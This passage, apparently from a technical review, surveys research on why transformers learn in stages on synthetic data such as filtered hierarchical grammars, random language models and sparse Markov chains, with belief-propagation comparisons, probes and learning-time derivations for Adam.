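Full tree (k = 0)          Filtered at k = 1

       x                          x
     /   \                      .   .
    y     y                    x     y
   / \   / \                  / \   / \
  x   y y   x                x   x y   x
```

The dotted links are independent draws. Given the root x, the left-hand and right-hand symbols are each x with probability 0.8. The filtered process can therefore combine an x with a y, as in the second tree, although no rule for x produces that pair. The rules still hold below the dotted links.

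For deeper filters, one multiplies the probabilities along the path from the root and adds up the possibilities. The first token under a root x, for example, is x with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78. (The published formula also contains the probabilities of the root itself, which don't belong in a probability that takes the root as given.)

Like the clones of natural text, filtered sequences keep only part of the original structure, but sampling them requires no trained generator or Markov chain.

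### Belief propagation as a yardstick

If someone knows the rules, they can compute the exact probabilities of any missing symbol by belief propagation. This algorithm sends messages along the links of the tree, first up to the root and then back down. A message is a list of weights, one for each symbol that a node could have. On the way up, a node with possible symbol p combines the messages from its left and right children:

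message(p) ∝ Σ over l and r of M(p; l, r) × left(l) × right(r)

where M(p; l, r) is the probability of the rule that turns p into the pair l r. On the way down, the messages carry what the rest of the sequence implies about each node. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the tree, although the number of possible trees grows exponentially.

In the sequence "x y x" followed by a masked token, the message from the first two tokens puts all its weight on y, because only y produces "x y". With y on the left, a root x must have produced "y y" (probability 0.2) and a root y must have produced "y x" (0.3). The downward message to the right-hand symbol therefore gives y a weight of 0.2 and x a weight of 0.3, or 0.4 and 0.6 after normalisation. Since the third token is x, an x parent must have produced "x x" (0.8) and a y parent "x y" (0.7). The weights for the masked token are 0.6 × 0.8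 = 0.48 for x and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for y, so it is x with probability 0.48/0.76 ≈ 0.63.

Belief propagation can also assume a filtered tree. Given the same three tokens, the predictor for k = 1 uses the left-hand y only as evidence about the root. It therefore gives the right-hand symbol equal probabilities of being x or y, and the masked token a probability of 0.53 of being x. The predictor for k = 2 uses every token as separate evidence about the root and gives 0.57. These differences are small on a single sequence, but over thousands of sequences they show which predictor a network most resembles. Garnier-Brun and colleagues measured the average KL divergence between the transformer's probabilities and those of each predictor.

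### The staircase in masked prediction

The transformer had four layers, the same as the number of rule levels in the tree, with one attention head per layer and 128-dimensional activations at each position. For masked prediction, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained it on 2^18 = 262,144 sequences with one token masked at a time. Four symbols can be arranged in 16 positions in 4^16 ≈ 4.3 billion ways, so the training set covers at most 0.006 per cent of them.

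The transformer's predictions first approached those of the predictors for short blocks, then those for longer blocks, and finally those for the full tree. Accuracy on test sets with different filters followed the same sequence in clear stages. The transformer took about 1,000 epochs, or roughly 8 million steps with batches of 32, to approach the best possible performance.

As in the four-token experiment, a lack of data can't explain why the later steps came late, because the model eventually reached the optimum on new sequences using the same 262,144 examples. Garnier-Brun and colleagues call the order of the steps consistent with Cagnetta and Wyart's argument about signal and noise. But that argument concerns the amount of data, so it can't by itself predict when each step comes during training. Weaker correlations could also take more training steps to learn, because they produce smaller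 gradients.

Networks learned the log-normal grammar in stages even though its correlations have no visible steps. This also weakens the possible explanation that networks learn the Random Hierarchy Model in stages only because its correlations fall in steps.

As in the random grammar, using a longer block also means combining more tokens, so the staircase doesn't separate range from interaction order. Even the predictor for k = 4 uses all 15 visible tokens to estimate the root, and averaging over the unknown root can create interactions among many tokens. Unlike the factored networks, the filters therefore don't rank predictors by interaction order.

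### Root classification and the fall in accuracy

In a second task, the transformer received the complete sequence and had to predict the root. With 2^17 = 131,072 labelled sequences, it reached perfect accuracy in about 10 epochs, or some 40,000 steps. Every token correlates directly with the root, so the label provides a training signal from the top of the tree, which masked prediction lacks. Masked prediction also required more sequences.

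The stages were less clearly separated in this task. During the first epochs, accuracy rose on test data at all filtering levels, because the transformer was learning how individual tokens and short blocks relate to the root. Later, accuracy kept rising on full and lightly filtered trees but fell on the most heavily filtered ones.

The small grammar shows the reason for the fall. Someone who knows all the rules reads the filtered example "x x y x" as an x followed by a y, which only a root y can produce, and so names the wrong root with complete confidence. A predictor matched to the filtered trees treats the two symbols as separate clues. In this grammar, its best strategy is to use only the right-hand symbol, and filtering doesn't change how that symbol relates to the root.

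| Predictor of the root | Accuracy on full trees | Accuracy on trees filtered at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the filtered trees | 75% | 75% |
| Matched to the full tree | 100% | 63% |

The same effect raised the Pythia models' loss on bigram text, but here belief propagation gives the exact accuracy at which the decline should end. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that the transformer ended at the full-tree predictor's accuracy on every filtered test set.

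In the reverse test, transformers trained on filtered trees were evaluated on full trees. They matched the accuracy of the predictor suited to their training data and reproduced its mistakes. Training on data from intermediate filters took noticeably more labelled sequences than training on the full tree, even though filtered data have less structure. Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute this to weaker correlations between distant tokens.

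### What agreement with the exact predictor shows

The transformer matched the probabilities as well as the accuracy. This is expected for the root of a full tree, where the exact prediction is the label itself. When the tree is filtered, the tokens don't fully determine the root, but the network still learned the correct probabilities from training examples that each supplied only one label.

Cross-entropy rewards exactly this, however, so any sufficiently flexible model with enough data should achieve it on sequences like those it trained on. Tests on other kinds of sequence are more informative. In masked prediction, the transformer's probabilities also stayed close to the exact ones when all the tokens were drawn uniformly at random. A model that had only memorised common sequences would probably fail this test.

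Garnier-Brun and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that the transformer approximates belief propagation. The agreement supports the claim that the network computes nearly the same function as belief propagation. But different calculations can give the same function, so we can't tell from the outputs whether the network passes anything like messages between positions. To investigate this, the researchers examined the attention weights and activations.

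### Attention maps by layer

The researchers averaged each layer's attention weights over 10,000 sequences. In a model trained on masked prediction with k = 4, the weights were nearly uniform. This makes sense because every visible token is a separate clue to the root, and the layer only has to gather them. With k = 3, each position attended mainly to its neighbour. With lighter filters, the blocks of strong attention grew to about the size of the blocks in the data.

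In the model trained on full trees, later layers attended over larger blocks, in the same order that belief propagation combines symbols on its upward pass. The attention maps for k = 1 looked almost the same. The tree has the same shape in both cases, and only the probabilities at the top differ.

This is good evidence that the structure of the data shapes the attention weights, because changing the filter changed the maps in a predictable way. The maps don't show what information the layers move or what the feedforward layers do with it. A model can also perform well without such an orderly arrangement. In root classification, blocks of the expected size appeared in the maps, but no layer corresponded clearly to a level of the tree, and accuracy was still optimal. That task allows more freedom because the final readout receives the activations at all 16 positions together, while in masked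 prediction all the information has to reach the masked position. A three-layer classifier also did about as well as a four-layer one, and only the one-layer classifier needed far more data.

### Finding the ancestors in the activations

To find out what each layer represents, Garnier-Brun and colleagues froze the trained network and attached a probe, a small classifier with 64 hidden units, after each layer. Each probe used the activations at one position to predict the ancestors of the token there, from its parent up to the root.

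Accuracy was high for ancestors up to one level above the layer's own place in the hierarchy and declined beyond that. The researchers attribute the extra level to the probe, which is powerful enough to do one more step of the calculation itself. However, the probe receives only one position, so any information it uses from elsewhere in the sequence must already be present at that position.

The filtered models serve as a control because their training data contain no reliable clues to the ancestors that filtering disconnects. Probes of their last layers identified the lower ancestors much better than the higher ones. Probing the second layer of the full-tree model gave similar results to probing the last layer of the model trained with k = 2. The first half of the full-tree network thus seems to reconstruct about as much of the tree as a whole network trained on blocks of four tokens.

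After masked-prediction training, the transformer's activations also contained information about the root, even though the root was never used as a label. The pretrained transformer then needed far fewer labelled sequences to learn to classify roots than one trained from scratch.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) therefore describes such results as hints about which syntactic information transformers use for parsing. A stronger test would alter the activations that encode one ancestor and check whether the masked prediction changes as the grammar requires. The probes were also run on networks at the end of training, so they can't show that the levels appeared one after another, as the staircase suggests.

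*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* fills this gap for a related task. In it, Parley applied probes to transformers after 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152 training steps. The transformers had to predict the last token in grammars with three levels and eight symbols, where rules have two or three children. At each stage of the loss, the hidden symbols required for that stage became readable from the activations. This evidence is more direct, but it is still a correlation between what the network represents and how well it predicts.

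### Can four layers hold the whole algorithm?

Belief propagation on a four-level tree needs four steps up and four down, but the transformer has only four layers. An earlier proposal for parsing trees of unknown shape needed twice as many layers as tokens, which would be 32 here. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore worked out by hand how a transformer with one head per layer could make an exact prediction in four layers.

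In their construction, attention depends only on position. In the first layer, each token collects the message from its sibling. In the second, it collects the message from the neighbouring pair, then from the neighbouring four tokens, and in the last layer from the other half of the sequence. The feedforward layer combines the new message with the one already at that position to get the message for the next ancestor. This requires products, which one can obtain from squares:

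uv = ½[(u + v)² − u² − v²]

The usual feedforward units can't square a number exactly, but they can approximate the curve with straight pieces.

To avoid a separate downward pass, each position keeps a conditional answer for every possible ancestor until the ancestor is identified. In the earlier example of "x y x" and a masked token, the masked position has two answers after the first layer. If its parent is x, the token is x with weight 0.8, and if its parent is y, the token is y with weight 0.7. The second layer adds the information that the left-hand symbol is y. A root x would then need a y on the right, which gives the token y a weight of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A root y would need an x, which gives the token x a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The roots are equally likely, so the probability of x is 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63, the same as before, but computed with two layers instead of two steps up and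 two down.

With q symbols and ℓ levels, the construction needs each position to store q² + 2q + ℓ numbers. For this grammar that is 28, well below the 128 available. The construction proves that the architecture has room for the algorithm, apart from the approximated squares, and its attention pattern resembles the one that Garnier-Brun and colleagues observed. It doesn't prove that training arrives at these weights, and nobody has found the stored conditional answers in a trained network. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* notes more generally that what transformers can express does not account for what they do in practice.

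The match between layers and levels also depends on the tree having a fixed shape. When Parley trained three-layer transformers on three-level trees of the same shape, a probe could recover the best prediction for each stage after the corresponding layer. With trees of varying shape, the loss first levelled off near 1.21 nats, the value for a predictor that uses only the last three tokens and so can't distinguish a true triple from a pair preceded by the end of another group. The loss then fell to about 0.69 nats, once the network could use the preceding triple to infer that the last three tokens belonged together.

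For these varying trees, three-layer networks never reached the lowest possible loss, even with wider layers and about 10 million training steps. Parley conjectures that at least four layers are needed, one more than the number of levels. Six layers trained better, and twelve brought no further gain. In both the six-layer and twelve-layer networks, the highest hidden symbol became readable around the middle layers, and the remaining layers gradually improved the prediction of the last token. This looks more like an upward pass followed by a downward one than the compressed four-layer construction.

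## Dense and sparse grammars: when the stages appear and when they merge

In all the tree-structured languages so far, transformers learned to predict tokens from close relatives in the tree before distant ones. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found grammars for which a transformer learns to use both at the same time. In their four-token sequences, the last token has one sibling and two cousins. Whether the network learns to use the sibling before the cousins depends on how many rules each symbol commonly uses.

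### Random rule weights and their phases

The grammars belong to the Random Language Model. DeGiuli (2018), in *Random Language Model*, proposed it to find out which properties of language are typical of grammars in general. The Random Hierarchy Model gives each symbol m equally likely rules and forbids the rest. The Random Language Model allows every rule but makes some far more likely than others. With V symbols, each symbol has V² possible rules, one for every ordered pair of children, and each rule has a random weight

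w = exp(b·√(ln V)·g)

where g comes from the standard normal distribution. A rule's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all V² weights for the same parent. The parameter b sets how uneven the weights are. (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta write β, which is also the usual letter for the decay of correlations with distance.) At b = 0 all rules are equally likely. With V = 48, a rule whose g is 1 higher than another's is about 11 times as likely at b = 1.2 and about 134,000 times as likely at b = 6.

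A short calculation gives the effective number of rules per symbol. About V^(2 − c²/(2b²)) of the V² rules have a weight near V^c. Together they have a weight of V^(2 − c²/(2b²) + c), which is largest at c = b². Most of the probability therefore belongs to about

M = V^(2 − b²/2)

rules. For V = 48 and b = 1.2, that is 142 of the 2,304 possible rules, and Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta call such a grammar dense. At b = 2, M stops growing with V. Above that value the grammar is sparse, because a few of the largest weights take most of the probability. For large V, two expansions of the same symbol then use the same rule with probability 1 − 2/b, which is two-thirds at b = 6.

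*Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt, 2026) locates this change and two earlier ones. Every frequency in the grammar is a sum of rule weights. The frequency of a particular pair of siblings is the sum of V weights, one for each possible parent. The frequency of a single child is the sum of V² weights, because its sibling can vary too. If the weights are similar, their differences average out, and sums of the same length are nearly equal. As b grows, the largest weights begin to stand out, first in the short sums and later in the long ones. Pairs of siblings therefore become correlated while all single symbols are still about equally frequent.

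| Value of b | What begins there | M at V = 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | Siblings correlate | 875 |
| 1 | Some symbols become more frequent than others | 333 |
| 2 | Rule use freezes on a few rules per symbol | 1 |

Giorlandino and colleagues use a temperature x = 1/(2b²), so their thresholds are 1, ½ and ⅛. As the number of symbols increases, the entropy per symbol grows with its logarithm when b is less than 2 but stays bounded when b is greater than 2.

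These transitions are sharp only in the limit of infinitely many symbols. Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021), in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, argued that a finite grammar has a gradual crossover instead of a transition. The two results are compatible because Giorlandino and colleagues make the spread of the weights grow with the number of symbols. According to *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, real grammars approach the limit very slowly because the theory depends on the logarithm of the number of symbols. In DeGiuli's simulations, the entropy began to drop at a point corresponding to b ≈ 1.4 for 40 hidden symbols. So in experiments with a few dozen symbols, b = 2 is in the middle of a gradual change.

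### Learning times in dense and sparse grammars

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained transformers with two attention blocks to predict the last token, using the Adam optimiser and 128 new sequences at every step. The reference values for the loss are again H(X4|X3) for the sibling alone and H(X4|X1,X2,X3) for the full context.

At b = 1.2 the loss first fell from ln V to the sibling value, stayed there for a long time, and then fell to the full-context value. To measure how the time of each drop depends on V, the researchers rescaled each drop to run from 1 to 0, divided the training step by V^s, and looked for the exponent s at which the curves for different vocabularies coincide. The first drop comes after a time proportional to V and the second after a time proportional to V³. The ratio of the second time to the first therefore grows as V² and is 16 times as large at V = 48 as at V =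 12. The second drop should take 2.4 times as long at V = 64 as at V = 48, and the V = 64 runs did not complete it within the available training time.

At b = 6, the loss fell from ln V to the full-context value without a plateau, and the time this took was roughly proportional to √V.

| Grammar | What the network learns to use | Exponent s | Increase in time when V doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (b = 1.2) | Sibling | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 2.0 times |
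| Dense (b = 1.2) | Full context | 3.04 ± 0.34 | 8.2 times |
| Boundary (b = 2) | Sibling | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 1.7 times |
| Boundary (b = 2) | Full context | 2.06 ± 0.37 | 4.2 times |
| Sparse (b = 6) | Sibling and cousins together | 0.44 ± 0.03 | 1.4 times |

The runs at b = 2 used a smaller network and batches of 64, so their times are not directly comparable with those of the other runs. Their results are still consistent with a gradual change, since the two stages are closer together than in the dense grammar.

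The exponents come from a narrow range of vocabularies, 12 to 64 symbols for the first dense stage and 12 to 48 for the second dense stage and the sparse grammar. They also depend on the loss level used to measure the time. For the first dense stage, using the half-way point gives 1.05 instead of 1.00, a larger difference than the stated error. The error on the V³ law is much larger, and an exponent of 2.7 would fit the data as well as 3.4. But these uncertainties are too small to account for the difference between the exponents of the two dense stages.

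### Why the stages merge

In the Random Hierarchy Model, each additional level of the tree divides a token's typical correlation with the last token by m, the number of rules per symbol. Weaker correlations take longer to learn. If each symbol effectively has one rule, the division barely changes the correlation, so cousins are about as informative as siblings.

In the extreme case, every symbol has exactly one rule. The root then determines the entire sequence, so with V = 48 the language has at most 48 sentences. Any one of the first three tokens, sibling or cousin, narrows the list to a few candidates. A network could learn this language by memorising the list, without representing Z1 or Z2.

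A comparison of network depths supports this reading. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained networks with one and two attention blocks on identical grammars. At b = 6, the two performed almost identically all the way to the lowest possible loss. At b = 2, they were indistinguishable during the first part of the descent, but the one-block network then stalled above the minimum, while the two-block network reached it. The second block helped only in the grammar with a separate second stage. Within each grammar, the two networks are well matched, but the b = 2 runs used a smaller model than the b = 6 runs, so the comparison between grammars is less clean than the one between depths.

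A sparse grammar has no visible second stage, although a long plateau should show up in the comparison of depths, which plots the loss on a logarithmic scale covering three decades. On an ordinary plot, the plateau would be easy to overlook because the cousins add so little. With a single random rule per symbol and large V, the sibling alone leaves about 0.36 nats of uncertainty, and the full context leaves almost none. For V = 48, that difference is 9 per cent of the total descent from 3.87 nats.

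The optimiser can't explain the difference, because the dense and sparse runs at b = 1.2 and b = 6 both used Adam. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* also used Adam and fresh data, with 18 rules per symbol, and found clear stages. Tree-structured data therefore produces stages only if its dependencies differ in strength, as they do in a grammar with many rules per symbol.

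### How Adam sets the first learning time

The exponents 1 and ½ already appear with two-token sequences, where a single rule produces both tokens. In this case, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derived the exponents for a simple bigram model, a table of logits whose first update for tokens x and y is proportional to P(x,y) − P(x)/V.

Plain SGD moves each logit in proportion to this average update. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The size of the gradient cancels, and what matters is how consistent its direction is from one batch to the next. For a batch of B examples, let

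SNR = (average gradient) × √B / (standard deviation for one example)

be the signal-to-noise ratio. With a learning rate η, Adam moves the logit by η·SNR/√(1 + SNR²) per step. When the noise dominates, this is approximately η·SNR. The learning time is the distance the logit has to travel, divided by this speed.

In the sparse grammar, which has one rule per parent, a permitted pair occurs in a fraction 1/V of the examples. The pair's logit receives an update of nearly 1 when the pair occurs and close to 0 otherwise, so the average update is about 1/V and the standard deviation is about 1/√V. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation is therefore about 1/√V. Since the predictions start at 1/V, the logits have to move by about ln V to separate permitted from forbidden tokens.

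In the dense grammar, every pair occurs with a probability near 1/V², so the standard deviation of the update is about 1/V. Let ρ be the typical relative deviation of P(y|x) from 1/V. The average update is only ρ/V², because the uniform part of the frequencies matches the model's initial predictions and cancels. The logit also has to move only by about ρ. A stronger correlation therefore makes the logit move faster on average but also requires it to move proportionally farther, so the learning time does not depend on ρ.

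| | Sparse grammar | Dense grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Average update | 1/V | ρ/V² |
| Standard deviation for one example | 1/√V | 1/V |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | √(B/V) | ρ√B/V |
| Distance to travel | about ln V | ρ |
| Steps with Adam | ln V·√(V/B)/η | V/(η√B) |
| Steps with plain SGD | V·ln V/η | V²/η |

Plain SGD would be slower by a factor that grows with V in both cases, because rare pairs produce small gradients and SGD takes correspondingly small steps.

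The factor √B agrees with existing advice on batch sizes. Per example, Adam's progress is proportional to η/√B, so a larger batch needs a learning rate that grows as √B to make the same progress on the same data. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives this square-root rule differently, by approximating training with a stochastic differential equation.

To test the predicted times, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained the logit table itself with batches of two examples and vocabularies of 128 to 512 tokens. The time to complete half the descent grew as √V·ln V at b = 6 and as V at b = 1.2, as predicted. The dense runs later levelled off above the lowest possible loss and then got slightly worse. The argument doesn't cover this because it applies only to the start of learning.

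The argument is weaker for the transformers. In the dense case it requires ρ to be at most about 1, but at b = 1.2 the measured value was between 0.95 and 1.55. In the sparse case it requires batches no larger than about V, but the transformers used batches of 128 examples, and V was at most 48. With such large batches, Adam moves every logit by nearly η per step, and the time no longer grows as a power of V. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta therefore use the derivation only as a heuristic for transformers.

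The logarithm also affects the measured exponent. Between V = 12 and V = 48, ln V grows by a factor of 1.56, equivalent to a power-law exponent of 0.32. The small-batch formula √V·ln V would therefore give an apparent exponent of 0.82, far above the measured 0.44. In Adam's full formula with B = 128, the time is proportional to ln V·√(1 + V/128), which gives an apparent exponent of 0.40. If the transformer behaves like the logit table, most of its measured exponent comes from the logarithm, and the agreement with ½ is partly a coincidence. Experiments with larger vocabularies or smaller batches would settle this.

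Kunstner and Bach also found a square root for sign descent, but theirs comes from the unequal frequencies of tokens. They compute every gradient from the full dataset, so there is no sampling noise. In the derivation for the random grammar, the square root comes from sampling noise and disappears when the batches are large. The similar exponents are therefore not evidence for each other.

The derivation also suggests that the delay before the first stage comes from the optimiser rather than from a shortage of data. In the dense grammar, about V² sequences are enough to distinguish the sibling correlations from sampling noise. For V = 48 that is 2,304 sequences, or 18 batches. With a learning rate of 0.001, the formula V/(η√B) gives about 4,200 steps for Adam to move the logits far enough to use these correlations.

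### The second stage has no theory yet

Nobody has derived the V³ law. The logit table has only the sibling as input, so it can't describe how a network learns to use the cousins. The grouping argument of Cagnetta and Wyart doesn't directly apply because it relies on each pair of tokens having only one possible parent. In a dense grammar with V = 48 and b = 1.2, each of the 48 parents has 142 common rules, and there are only 2,304 pairs, so an average pair has about three likely parents. Seeing both tokens of a pair therefore narrows down the hidden symbol but doesn't identify it.

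Repeating the runs with different learning rates would help show whether the long plateau reflects a lack of data or slow optimisation. If optimisation is the limit, halving the learning rate should roughly double the number of sequences needed, but if the only limit is data, that number should not change.

All these results come from two-level trees. A deeper dense grammar might add a plateau for each level, as the Random Hierarchy Model does, but the experiments don't test this or show how the exponents would continue beyond V and V³.

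Natural language's place on this scale is uncertain. Giorlandino and colleagues suggest that it is near b = 2, because the model reproduces Heaps' law for vocabulary growth there. Heaps' law is weak evidence for this placement, though, since it also follows from Zipf's law without any grammar. In the experiments at b = 2, the two stages were still separate but closer together than in the dense grammar.

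## Markov chains: attention heads that find the most informative positions first

In the random grammars, tokens further away in the tree correlate more weakly with the last token, so a transformer could be learning either the closest tokens first or the most strongly correlated ones first. A Markov chain lets an experimenter separate the two by choosing how much each past position matters. In a chain of order w, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last w tokens, so bigram text is a chain of order 1. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and w = 12, an unrestricted chain would need a separate list of probabilities for each of 50¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ contexts.

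Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, used a much simpler chain of order 12. They divided the 12 positions into three groups of four and gave each group a 50-by-50 matrix A_k. A candidate a for the next token has the score

score(a) = Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i A_k(a, x_i)

where i runs over the n_k positions in group k and x_i is the token i positions back. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Each matrix is a random orthogonal matrix, whose entries are typically about 1/√50 ≈ 0.14, multiplied by a scale that sets the group's importance.

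| Positions back | Scale | Typical contribution to a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 28.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 to 8 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 9 to 12 | 10 | 0.7 |

Each term in the score links the next token to a single past token, as in factored attention. A transformer can therefore extend its range without combining more tokens in one term, which it cannot do with most n-grams and grammars.

### Three heads on the same positions

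The transformer had one block with three attention heads, enough for one head per group. Yüksel and colleagues trained it with the AdamW optimizer on 9,000 sequences, each with 20 tokens to predict. Training took 2,000 steps with batches of 3,000 sequences, or about 670 passes through the data.

They compared the model's predictions with those of three rules: one that keeps only the nearest group's term in the score, one that keeps the nearest two, and the full rule. The KL divergence reached its minimum first for the one-group rule, then for the two-group rule, and finally for the full rule. The shortened rules are probably too confident, because they ignore the uncertainty from the missing positions. But they also trained transformers that received only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens, and the unrestricted model approached these in the same order, from the shortest context to the longest.

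The attention weights show what the heads were doing in the meantime.

| Step | Where the three heads attend |
|---|---|
| 0 | Evenly to all positions |
| 60 | All mainly to the nearest group, one of them slightly to the middle group |
| 300 | Two to the nearest group, one to the middle group |
| 1,000 | One to each group |

Yüksel and colleagues call the first part of training competitive, because all heads converge on the same positions, and the later part cooperative, because the heads specialise. The stages still appeared when the researchers drew new sequences at every step, so the stages don't depend on repeating a fixed dataset. They also appeared with SGD, and after the researchers removed the feedforward layer, the normalisation and the residual connections.

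The model needed small initial differences between its heads to learn more than one pattern. Smaller initial attention weights slowed the progression, and when all of these weights started at zero, the model learned only one pattern, because identical heads receive identical gradients and so stay identical.

### A distant group as the most important

In the main experiment the nearest group is also the most important, so either distance or signal strength could explain the order of learning. Yüksel and colleagues separated the two in an additional run that extended the chain to 14 positions. The tokens 13 and 14 positions back were the most important group, followed by those 9 to 12 back and then the nearest eight. The transformer again learned the groups in order of importance, this time from far to near. This is direct evidence that signal strength determines the order, at least when attention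 can reach every position equally easily.

The researchers add that the stages are generally easier to see when the most important group is furthest away, and conclude that the sequential structure of the task also affects learning. The group sizes could also explain this result. If the three scales were the same as before, averaging over two, four and eight tokens would give typical contributions of about 2.9, 1.2 and 0.5. The strongest signal would then be nearly six times the weakest, compared with about three times in the main experiment. Reversing the order with equal group sizes would show whether distance itself has an effect.

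Yüksel and colleagues also varied the ratio between successive scales. When each scale was 1.3 times the next, the three stages overlapped, and at 1.5 they were easier to distinguish. When all scales were equal, the model still learned one group first and then the other two together. A first plateau can therefore occur even without differences in importance, because all the heads initially learn the same pattern.

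### Equations for the heads

To explain the two phases, Yüksel and colleagues analysed a regression problem with a squared loss. Only one position per group matters, and tokens at different positions are uncorrelated, unlike in a real Markov chain. The correct output is the sum of the contributions G_i·x_i, plus noise. The matrix G_i is zero for irrelevant positions, and its size m_i is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The matrices are orthogonal, so the products of corresponding entries in any two of them add up to zero.

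Head k has a value matrix V_k and gives position i the attention weight s_k(i). Together the heads apply the matrix Σ_k s_k(i)V_k to position i. Let R_i be the part of G_i that is still missing. Apart from the noise, the loss is half the sum of the squared sizes of the R_i, and under gradient flow

dV_k/dt = Σ_i s_k(i) R_i

dq_k(i)/dt = s_k(i) [g_k(i) − Σ_j s_k(j) g_k(j)], with g_k(i) = ⟨V_k, R_i⟩

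The q_k(i) are the numbers that softmax turns into attention weights, and ⟨V, R⟩ is the sum of the products of the corresponding entries of V and R. Attention therefore moves towards positions where the head's value matrix already resembles what is missing.

Suppose all value matrices start at zero and attention is uniform over T positions. Every g_k(i) is then zero, so attention doesn't move at first. The value matrices grow towards the average of all the G_i, after which g_k(i) is proportional to m_i². A position 1.7 times as important as the next therefore initially attracts attention 2.9 times as strongly.

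Yüksel and colleagues proved that if all heads start identical and attend at least as much to the most important position as to any other, they all end up attending only to that position. Each of the h heads then contributes an equal share, G_1/h, of the matrix G_1. If the heads initially differ by a small amount ε, the difference grows at most exponentially, so they stay similar for a time of order ln(1/ε).

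For m = 2.89, 1.7 and 1, the values in the simulation, the squared error excluding noise is 12.2 at the start, 3.9 after the first stage and 1 after the second. The second stage began at about time 25 and the third at about time 300.

The delay before a head leaves position 1 comes from the factor s_k(i) in the second equation. Once a head attends almost exclusively to one position, its attention to the others is close to zero and hardly changes. If a little attention b remains on position 2, the head's value matrix picks up part of G_2 at a rate proportional to b. Attention shifts to position 2 only when this part is large enough. If the other heads adjust instantly and only these two positions receive attention, the wait is about 0.89/(m_2·b). With m_2 = 1.7, that is 52 for b = 0.01 and 520 for b = 0.001. In factored attention, by contrast, the wait before leaving the zero solution grew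 only logarithmically when pairs were correlated.

While the moving head still attends to position 1, it also applies the part of G_2 it has just learned to the wrong token. The remaining heads compensate by learning a small negative multiple of G_2, which fades once the moving head has left position 1. The same negative components appeared in the transformer trained on the Markov chain, which supports using the simpler equations to explain it.

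The researchers proved that, in this second phase, a single free head converges to position 2 and the matrix G_2. The proof assumes that the other heads adjust instantly, that the free head's attention already leans slightly towards position 2, and that it never returns entirely to position 1. A similar theorem covers each later head, provided that the earlier ones have finished learning. No theorem covers the whole system from the uniform start to the end. Approximate arguments and simulation fill the gaps between the theorems. In the simulation, the simplified equations closely followed the full ones when restarted at times 25 and 300.

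### Fewer stages with less data

When Yüksel and colleagues trained the transformer on datasets below certain critical sizes, the later stages of learning did not occur. With the least data, the model learned to use only the most important positions, as it does early in training, so its predictions resembled those of a transformer with a shorter context.

Early stopping, which keeps the weights from the step with the lowest loss on held-out data, can help here because each additional position adds a matrix that the model has to estimate from noisy examples. In the regression problem with 50-dimensional tokens and a noise variance of 1 in each output, fitting a position's 2,500 matrix entries by least squares to N examples adds a squared error of about 2,500/N, even if the correct position is given. Using the position lowers the total error only if m_i² is larger than 2,500/N. For m = 2.89,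 1.7 and 1, that takes about 300, 870 and 2,500 examples.

With 1,500 examples, the third position is not worth learning:

| Positions used | Error from missing signal | Error from estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 0 | 12.2 |
| First | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| First and second | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| All three | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A model that stops training after the second stage has lower error than one that goes on to fit all three positions. Training reaches the strongest signals first, so stopping early leaves out the weakest ones. One can use held-out loss to decide when to stop, without choosing a context length. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the amount of data needed, but they have not proved it.

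The thresholds in this example scale as 1/m_i², just as those in Cagnetta and Wyart's theory scale as one over the squared correlation. Distance matters in that theory only because it weakens the correlation. So with little data and the order of importance reversed, a transformer should keep the tokens 13 and 14 positions back and ignore the nearest eight. The reversed run did not test this, because it did not vary the amount of data.

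### Rules inferred from the sequence itself

In the chain above, the same matrices generate every sequence, so the model can store them in its weights. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) had earlier used a different chain for each sequence, with a vocabulary of two or three tokens and random transition probabilities, so the model has to infer the probabilities from the sequence it is reading.

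After the sequence "a b a b b a b a", a uniform predictor gives each possible next token a probability of one half. A unigram predictor does the same, because a and b each occur four times. A bigram predictor counts which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the last token, a. All three were followed by b, so if the transition probabilities were drawn uniformly at random, the best estimate of the probability of b is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

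Edelman and colleagues found that transformers with two attention layers first made uniform predictions, then used unigram counts for a long time, and then quickly switched to bigram counts. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Networks with one layer never switched to bigram counts. On chains of order 2, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages, from uniform predictions to trigram counts. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the study assumed unlimited data, so it observed these stages only as training time increased.

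The unigram stage seems to delay the bigram solution. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that unigram counts carried no information, the transformers learned the bigram rule much faster, even when tested on the original chains. In factored attention, the simpler statistics helped instead, because pair correlations built up the weights needed for three-token terms. Whether an early solution helps or hinders therefore depends on whether the network can reuse its weights.

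Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why a network can stay at such a solution for so long. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to any weight θ is

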